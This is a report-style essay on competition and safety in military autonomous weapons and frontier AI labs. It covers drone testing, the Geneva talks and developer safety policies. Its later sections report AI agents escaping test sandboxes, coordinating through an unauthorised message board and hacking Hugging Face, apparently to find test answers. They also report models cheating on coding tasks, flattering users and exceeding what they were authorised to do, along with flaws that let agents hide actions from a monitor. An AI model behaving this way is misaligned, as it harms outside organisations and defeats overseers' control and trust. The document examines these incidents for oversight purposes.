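A new version may reach the front within weeks, and a minor fix within days. Units send videos and complaints straight to manufacturers, and workshops near the fighting swap radios, cameras and software themselves. Much of the testing therefore happens in combat. Peacetime procedures would often be too slow to be useful, since the enemy may change its jamming before the trials end.

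Price also affects how much reliability an army will pay for. Suppose a $500 drone hits its target one time in five, so that each hit costs $2,500. A better-tested version costs $3,000 and hits four times in five, so each hit costs $3,750. The army gets more hits for its money from the less reliable drone. However, this calculation leaves out the harm done when a drone misses its target and hits someone else.

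Ukraine also rewards results directly. Its units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and spend the points on equipment in an online marketplace. But a video of one drone's successful strike does not show whether another drone from the same batch hit a farmhouse.

Very little is publicly known about such mistakes. Cheap cameras can lose a target in smoke or fog, and a decoy may fool the software as it would a pilot. Neither army has much reason to publish its errors, and a drone that explodes destroys most of the evidence. The lack of well-documented cases of autonomous drones attacking the wrong people is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

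Competition has clearly sped up drone development here, because each side changes its drones when the other learns to counter the previous ones. It is less clear that this has made the drones more dangerous to bystanders than slower procedures would have, because a drone that follows a marked target may miss less often than one that loses contact with its pilot.

### China's programme and its doubts

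At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles, including four-legged robots. The parade is poor evidence of what these vehicles can do autonomously, because they may need remote operators or may not yet work well. China has not published anything like the American reports on test failures.

The best public evidence of Chinese attitudes to reliability comes from military and technical journals. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 59 articles by Chinese defence experts, including officers and defence-industry researchers, for a 2024 report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Many of the experts doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war and worried that an enemy could deceive the systems. They also thought the Chinese armed forces lacked good data and adequate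 ways to test complicated weapons.

The shortage of data is partly due to China not having fought a major war since 1979, which leaves it with few recordings of real combat for training AI. Recordings of exercises can replace some of these, but a system trained on them may learn how Chinese units imitate an enemy rather than how the enemy fights.

These worries are about risks to China itself. Officers fear that their weapons will fail, be fooled or escape their command, and this fear could slow a programme even if the government thinks it is behind its rivals. The Communist Party also insists on firm control of the army and may be reluctant to hand decisions to a machine. But most of the articles predate the recent improvement in AI, and officers who write about a problem may be asking for money to solve it. The articles also do not show that China has delayed any particular weapon.

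China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it has described these so narrowly that they include only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could sign this ban without giving up much.

### Weapons that fail their own side

Two series of failures in 2025 test the idea that armies will be careful for their own sake. The first happened in Replicator, which the Pentagon began in 2023 with the stated aim of fielding thousands of drones by August 2025 to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles.

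In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into its side, shot over its deck and fell back into the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the sea. Rescuers pulled him out. Reuters, which reported both accidents that August, attributed them to software failures and human error. Communication had broken down between the boats' systems and autonomy software from other companies.

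People noticed at once that the fault had endangered American personnel, and the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. Risk to a military's own personnel is supposed to prompt this kind of response.

The second series involved Anduril, an American weapons company that has grown quickly by promising to develop weapons faster than its older rivals. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using its software had stopped responding and drifted during a naval exercise in May. Sailors warned in a report that such failures could lead to deaths. In August, a test of an Anduril system that rams hostile drones started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Ukrainian soldiers had more serious complaints about its Altius attack drones, which crashed and missed their targets. The soldiers stopped using the drones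 in 2024.

Anduril answered that failures are a normal part of testing quickly. This is largely right. A test is a good place for a boat to break down, and a company that never has a failed test may be choosing easy tests. The drifting boats had also shut down as a precaution, which is better than following bad instructions, although a stationary boat can still endanger other traffic.

The Altius's failures in Ukraine are harder to excuse because soldiers found them in combat. But the soldiers' response supports the view that users restrain careless makers. They saw that the drone did not work and switched to others, which they could not have done if they had been given only one kind.

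None of these reports proves that competition caused the faults, since new machines also fail in programmes that nobody is rushing. Haste is a plausible contributor, because Replicator's deadline gave the US Navy a reason to combine boats and software from several companies quickly, and start-ups such as Anduril compete with each other for contracts as well as with China. There is stronger evidence that the faults led to corrections, because the paused contract and the abandoned drones followed directly from the failures.

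These faults were also easy for the users to see, which rare mistakes in identifying a target are not.

### When civilians are harmed

An army may not know that it has hit foreign civilians, or may have no reason to investigate. According to Anews, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack, so victims may be unable to show that a weapon's autonomy was to blame. Without such proof, civilian deaths put little pressure on the weapon's engineers or the officers who approved it.

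Gallego's letter describes one way civilian deaths can harm the military that causes them. If an American weapon kills people in an allied country, that country may stop letting the United States use its bases. He therefore asked what protects civilians in allied countries, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff to study and prevent harm to civilians. The risk of losing bases gives the military much less reason to protect civilians in an enemy country, whose government has no base access to withdraw.

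The Pentagon moved in early 2025 to close offices that worked on reducing civilian harm, according to press reports. Like the cut to the testing office, this fitted a wider reduction in staff and a belief that rules were holding soldiers back. It does not show that competition over autonomous weapons was the cause. But nobody appears to have proposed closing the offices that investigate crashes of American aircraft, which suggests that the Pentagon does not treat civilian harm and aircraft crashes as equally important.

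Reliability protects civilians only if the army using the weapons is trying to avoid harming them. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had used drones to attack civilians around Kherson, in southern Ukraine, and that the killings were crimes against humanity. The pilots could see their victims on a screen, so neither better target recognition nor a requirement for human control would have saved them.

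### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States could reduce the pressure to cut safety by accepting the same rules. Before the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating such rules for autonomous weapons. By the middle of the conference week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

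The convention works by consensus, so one state can stop the rest. Russia delayed the opening day with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what followed. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account is unusually detailed about the wording:

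1. A majority first backed talks on a legally binding protocol, to be finished by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, states had put its main terms in brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. One suggestion was to "consider and formulate" an instrument instead of negotiating a protocol.
3. On Friday night, supporters gave up the demand for a protocol and offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
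4. At about two on Saturday morning, a weaker text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. The expert group may recommend that it become a binding protocol, but no state has promised to accept one. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". It is, though Russia and the United States can each block such an instrument.

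Russia was the most obstructive at the end of the talks, and Løvold says the United States had helped to weaken the text. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names Israel as a third opponent of binding commitments. CNA says Russia and the United States resisted because they wanted more freedom to develop such weapons. This explanation is reasonable, since both have large programmes and neither trusts the other to keep a promise. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a drone was in autonomous mode.

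The United States and Russia had already removed several safeguards from the experts' text in September. These included requirements that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", and that a person verify a target chosen by AI before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026). Three months earlier, Trump had ordered that American military AI be reliable. His government apparently wants reliable weapons but does not want other countries to define reliability or hold it to account, so a state can care about its own risk and still reject a rule that would protect others.

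Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it in another forum where Russia and the United States have no veto. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, and most countries joined them, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced they were leaving the mine ban because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

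## How frontier AI developers have treated safety

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company would then add. Some governments now require developers to publish such policies, but the companies still write them and can change them. In 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened some of their promises, and both referred to rivals when they did so. Later in 2026, both paused some of their work after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies.

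### Shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that testers had fewer resources and were testing less thoroughly. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and sometimes less than a week with later models. Both articles and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relay the Financial Times report, so they aren't independent evidence of the cuts.

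City AM linked the change to competition from Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. That is plausible, since a rival can release first while a company is still testing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which appeared four days after the newspaper report, gave another reason. The company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. A company that makes a small change to an existing model doesn't need six months to check it. Automated tests quickly find known problems, but an expert may need weeks to think of a problem that nobody has looked for. OpenAI said it would keep some of these slower expert tests.

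Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, starts his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues from the premise that AI is hard to make safe and that being first brings rewards, so companies will cut corners unless somebody sets common standards and checks that they are met. Companies' reports on new models describe outside tests that lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

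Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. If they explained all of it, he argues, developers would be fixing a larger share of known or easy-to-find problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users found that Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming tools cheated on some tasks.

His test is sensible, but a few examples can't give a reliable result. Newer models do more, so they have more ways to go wrong. If a developer catches 90 of 100 problems in one model and 180 of 200 in the next, the public sees 10 faults and then 20, even though the testing is just as good. Only the companies could supply the figures needed to apply the test properly.

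Brundage's second example is security against theft. Researchers at RAND found that frontier developers were years away from a reliable defence against skilled state hackers, yet the developers expected to build extremely capable systems within months or a few years. A hacker reportedly stole secrets from OpenAI in 2023, and US prosecutors accused a Chinese national of stealing trade secrets from Google. A developer whose model is stolen also loses its lead, so it has a selfish reason to invest in security. The weak defences suggest that competitors in a hurry may neglect even risks to themselves.

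### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open entirely new routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

OpenAI also gave itself permission to adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

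1. It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed.
2. It would acknowledge the adjustment in public.
3. It would judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a careless rival's release creates a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, and each other developer that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each could call its own contribution negligible, but if five relaxed their safeguards, the chance would reach 12.5 per cent. The fourth condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level. But if every developer stayed just above the least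 careful one, that developer would still roughly determine how safe all of them were.

Brundage pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if others did. He took this as an open admission that companies struggle to maintain high standards when they compete. However, these policies don't show that any company has relaxed its safeguards, and OpenAI could not use its clause in secret without breaking another promise.

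In the same update, OpenAI removed mass persuasion from the framework, a change that made the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). OpenAI had narrowed the framework to risks that met five criteria, including that the harm be severe, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It planned to handle persuasion through other rules, such as limits on the use of its products in political campaigns. OpenAI did not cite rivals as a reason for this change, so the change is not evidence of a race, even if it was unwise.

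### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It said it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

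Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a fuller argument. It says that the risk of catastrophe depends on every developer, so a pause by one could make the world less safe if others carried on with weak protections. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

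Gan's model only partly supports this argument. In the model, restraint by one developer lowers the chance of catastrophe, but by much less than a common rule would. Anthropic could reply that the model treats all developers as equally careful, whereas Anthropic expects the company that pauses to be more careful than those that don't. But other developers can also believe they are more careful than their rivals, as in Tan's model, and then nobody pauses.

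Rivals were not the only reason for the change. In a post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish.
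- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on safety and now gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards that one company can't build.** RAND researchers had described the highest level of protection against theft, which would stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". They thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

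The first and third problems would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. But a company without competitors could respond to an unclear test by waiting for a better one. Rivals make waiting harder, so they probably influenced how Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty even if they didn't cause it. The political problem is also related to racing, since American politicians often cite China when they oppose regulation.

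Anthropic kept some obligations, including a promise to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances, though Anthropic's models did not yet require this review in February. The company also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them, but says they are "not hard commitments". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. He credits the company for doing so openly, because he thinks it is better to admit that a promise won't be kept than to break it quietly.

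The policy's history also offers some evidence that competitors copy each other's safety measures. Within months of the first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, at what it called reasonable cost, and some other companies introduced similar filters. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", and it seems to have worked best for safeguards that were fairly cheap.

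Anthropic also listed some measures it would take if it were confident that other developers were doing the same. This makes the company a little like the conditionally safe developer in Han's model. Anthropic had issued four further versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by 8 July 2026, and the latest (2026) still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

### The Hugging Face incident

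In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. The test ran AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a long task with little supervision, on computers that OpenAI believed were isolated from the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

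OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. In early July, the agents' activity caused a breakdown in a shared system. The security staff's repair happened to wipe the message board, and OpenAI restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. The agents soon rebuilt the board. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

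OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal programming agents, but not on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in such a test when it added the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI could have made the incident much less likely by using safeguards it had already built.

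The public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI cut safety here to save time or money, though it may have. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it blames unclear procedures for the slow response. But it estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models, so a model that needs 100 chips would need about 20 more for monitoring. A company that competes for computing power has a reason to leave the monitors off wherever the danger looks small.

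### The pauses and how they ended

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued.

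OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its most capable models use tools. The system now alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is therefore the default at OpenAI, whereas Pentagon officials need a good reason to refuse a request for a counter-drone weapon.

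On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly set-up tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

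OpenAI paused again around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped training its most capable models and running them internally with tools. The Associated Press also linked the decision to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and blocked internet access before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could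 "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

OpenAI also held back products. When it began to release Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what people had authorised it to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

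### Before or after the damage

The companies acted at different points in these cases:

| Step in 2026 | What led to it | Had the problem already affected outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's two-week pause** | The break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra | Yes |
| **Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests and some training** | Break-ins at three organisations | Yes |
| **OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking abilities** | Evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level | No |
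| **OpenAI's 11-day pause** | A research model's unauthorised internet access | To a limited extent |
| **OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra** | Poor results in internal tests | No |

The companies were more cautious about releasing models than about training and testing them. They limited Astra and shelved its successor before customers ran into problems, but they stopped internal work only after models had escaped. This may be partly because they designed their safety policies mainly around release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, only models rated Critical needed safeguards during development. Another possible reason is that customers can complain about a bad product, while outsiders rarely know when an internal test is taking place. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

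OpenAI's restraint still counts even though it followed accidents, and those accidents gave the company selfish reasons for it. In July, its agents gained full control of one of its research clusters, a large group of linked computers. A developer that can't keep its models out of its own systems may lose its secrets, and perhaps its customers. The same kind of risk to itself led the Pentagon to pause a contract after its drone boats crashed.

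OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has not published a figure, and companies have some interest in making their caution sound expensive. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a seventh of a six-month lead, which is the low end of Scharre's estimate of the gap between leading American and Chinese laboratories.

The gaps between American developers may be much smaller. Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, while OpenAI's training was stopped. But OpenAI remained one of the leading developers, and it had started to release Astra on 3 September, less than three weeks after it announced the first pause. The episode shows that a competitor in the broad race will accept a delay of a few weeks, but nobody has yet tested whether one would accept a delay that made it lose the lead.

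In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard, and cited the August pause as proof that it meant this. The pause makes the promise more credible. But OpenAI decides for itself what is sufficient, and it would face the hardest decisions when a rival was close and the evidence was unclear.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies, developers would coordinate how fast they advanced, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did.

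The first step is the easiest for a company to take alone, because evaluators don't have to slow its work. A company that took the second step alone could lose its lead to a rival, and Gan cites Amodei himself for this objection. Anthropic had used much the same reasoning seven months earlier to justify dropping its promise to pause. Amodei was consistent in asking for joint restraint, but his essay did not commit Anthropic to slow down alone.

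Rivals responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Musk posted "Dario is right". Agreeing in public is easy, but Altman's promise was more useful because outsiders can check whether evaluators are working inside the company.

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He mentioned that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. If he is right, each company will delay a dangerous model out of self-interest, so no agreement is needed. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view. His argument is weaker for a model that seems safe enough to its developer but endangers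 everyone else, the situation that worries Armstrong, Tan and Gan.

If Meta carried on while the others slowed down, the others would still be exposed to any catastrophe Meta caused. But Zuckerberg didn't say that Meta would take advantage of a slowdown by others, and a company that objects to an agreement in advance sometimes joins once its competitors have.

These calls may also be partly commercial. The leading companies would gain if an agreed pace stopped smaller ones from catching up, and talk of dangerous models advertises how powerful the models are. Amodei could still be right even if such motives play a part. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just lost control of some of their agents, so their leaders had better evidence of danger than they had a year earlier.

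### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia made a weaker joint promise when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, including controls inside each company, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board, according to the Associated Press.

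The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks it risks only embarrassment or the president's displeasure, but his displeasure could matter to a company that depends on government contracts or export licences. Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the Accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

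The signatories did not agree to pause, to limit their speed or to withhold a model that fails a test. Gan expects the audits to have no effect on speed but thinks they could still reduce the danger by making companies put more effort into safety. For instance, an auditor could have asked OpenAI in June why its monitors did not cover its hacking tests, which would have been very useful and caused hardly any delay.

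Even an agreement without penalties can make cheating easier to notice. If five companies let an auditor in and the sixth makes excuses, the others and the public can see it. But this agreement covers only six companies, one of which mainly makes chips. None of them is Chinese, so a signatory can still cite foreign rivals as a reason to hurry.

### Who checks

The best public example of an outside check began before the Accord. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes unusual access. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who had to work on company devices that never left the building.

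Two people examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its models and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from it. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to get around security limits and act with all the permissions of the person using it. OpenAI had not reported either weakness in its August accounts of what had gone wrong. The pair found both within three weeks, which suggests that more outside checking would be worthwhile.

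The arrangement gave OpenAI a good deal of control over what the public learned. METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told the researchers it had repaired all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The researchers said they expected future reviews to be more open.

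This secrecy partly protects the public, because a full description of a weakness in the monitors could help an attacker or an AI agent that read it. It also protects OpenAI from competitors. Reuters reports that AI companies worry that an evaluator who has worked inside one laboratory could take its secrets to another. Competition can therefore weaken outside checks even at companies that want them.

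The two groups had also investigated the Hugging Face incident separately from OpenAI and published their own report on the same day as the company's, so outsiders don't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account. For the other steps, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies say. OpenAI announced its September pause and its restart, and Anthropic described its own halt, but nobody outside has shown how much work either company stopped. The report that GPT-4's successors got only days of testing came from people who spoke to a newspaper, and without them the public might not have heard about it.

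In September Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Most visiting testers see a nearly finished model for a few days, while employees can see problems as they arise. An evaluator with employee-like access might have heard about the message board in May. But evaluators could only ask OpenAI to act unless the company also agreed to let them stop a test or warn the public.

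## General-purpose models in military systems

Frontier developers sell their models to armed forces as well as to businesses, so a product of the race to AGI can end up in the competition over autonomous weapons. The developer's safety procedures then matter on the battlefield, and the military's demands may change how the developer treats safety. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over whether a developer can limit how the military uses its model.

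### From commercial model to military use

The best-documented case is Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, because the lawsuit made some of its military history public. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It reached them in four steps, some of which overlapped:

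1. **Contract.** In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Contractors also build Claude into products that they sell to the military.
2. **Security approval.** The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. Officials separately approved Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information.
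3. **Adaptation.** Anthropic made Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. The usage policy for this work allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations.
4. **Integration.** Contractors or military staff connect the model to other software and give it a job.

Anthropic loses most of its influence over how Claude is used when it supplies the model to the military. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes stop it. The monitor in Claude Gov, the government version, only records a risk score, which Anthropic can't see. Once the military has deployed a model, Anthropic can't change it or switch it off. The limits in the usage policy are terms of a contract, so Anthropic has to rely on the Pentagon to keep them.

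The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model, without supervision from Anthropic, before they approve it for operations. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with human answers.

How a general-purpose model is used determines which race it belongs to. It might only help people plan campaigns or choose targets. One example of targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project started in 2017. The American military and a NATO command use it, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. But a model that by itself chose targets and sent drones to attack them would be part of an autonomous weapon, even if clerks used the same model to write emails.

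### GenAI.mil and Agent Network

GenAI.mil and Agent Network, two of the seven leading projects in Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, show how different these jobs can be. The Department of War says GenAI.mil is meant to give the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff access to leading American models at all classification levels. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Hegseth lists it as an "enterprise" project, separate from those for warfighting and intelligence, so much of its use is presumably ordinary office work.

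Agent Network, a warfighting project, is supposed to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The agents could be involved in every step of an attack. The public description doesn't name the models or the weapons, or specify whether a person will approve each strike. "Decision support" suggests a person will, but "execution" suggests software might carry out some of the steps. The first demonstration was due by 9 July 2026.

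An officer who has found a chatbot on GenAI.mil reliable for summarising reports may also trust the same model when it suggests targets. That would be automation bias carried from one task to another, and the officer's good experience with reports would be poor evidence of how reliably the model suggests targets.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

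Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a use could be lawful and still harmful. He said these views came from knowing how his company's models fail. But Anthropic also said giving up its limits on these uses would contradict its deeply held values, so its objection was moral as well as technical.

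The Pentagon argued that commanders decide how to fight within the law and that no company should have a veto. Thayer (2026) makes a practical case for the same position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. Thayer argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses, because a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it won't refuse halfway through.

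A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reports. If so, the two sides disagreed less about current plans than about who should decide on later ones. They could also disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a gun that automatically fires at incoming aircraft counts as lethal autonomous warfare.

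Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Such a call would be useless during a missile attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operational decisions.

Trust fell further after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

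On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Using the Act would imply that Claude is essential to the military, which is hard to reconcile with designating it a danger.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the measures in an early ruling, which said the government had never before applied that label to an American company.

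| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| **Law that Hegseth used** | A military procurement law about sabotage by an "adversary" | A supply-chain security law about manipulation by "any person" |
| **Decision** | 27 August: the government's measures were unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| **Main reason** | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task |
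| **Effect** | Blocks the broader ban | Lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Judge Rita Lin in California did not believe officials really saw Anthropic as a saboteur. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Officials later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a model good at finding flaws in software.

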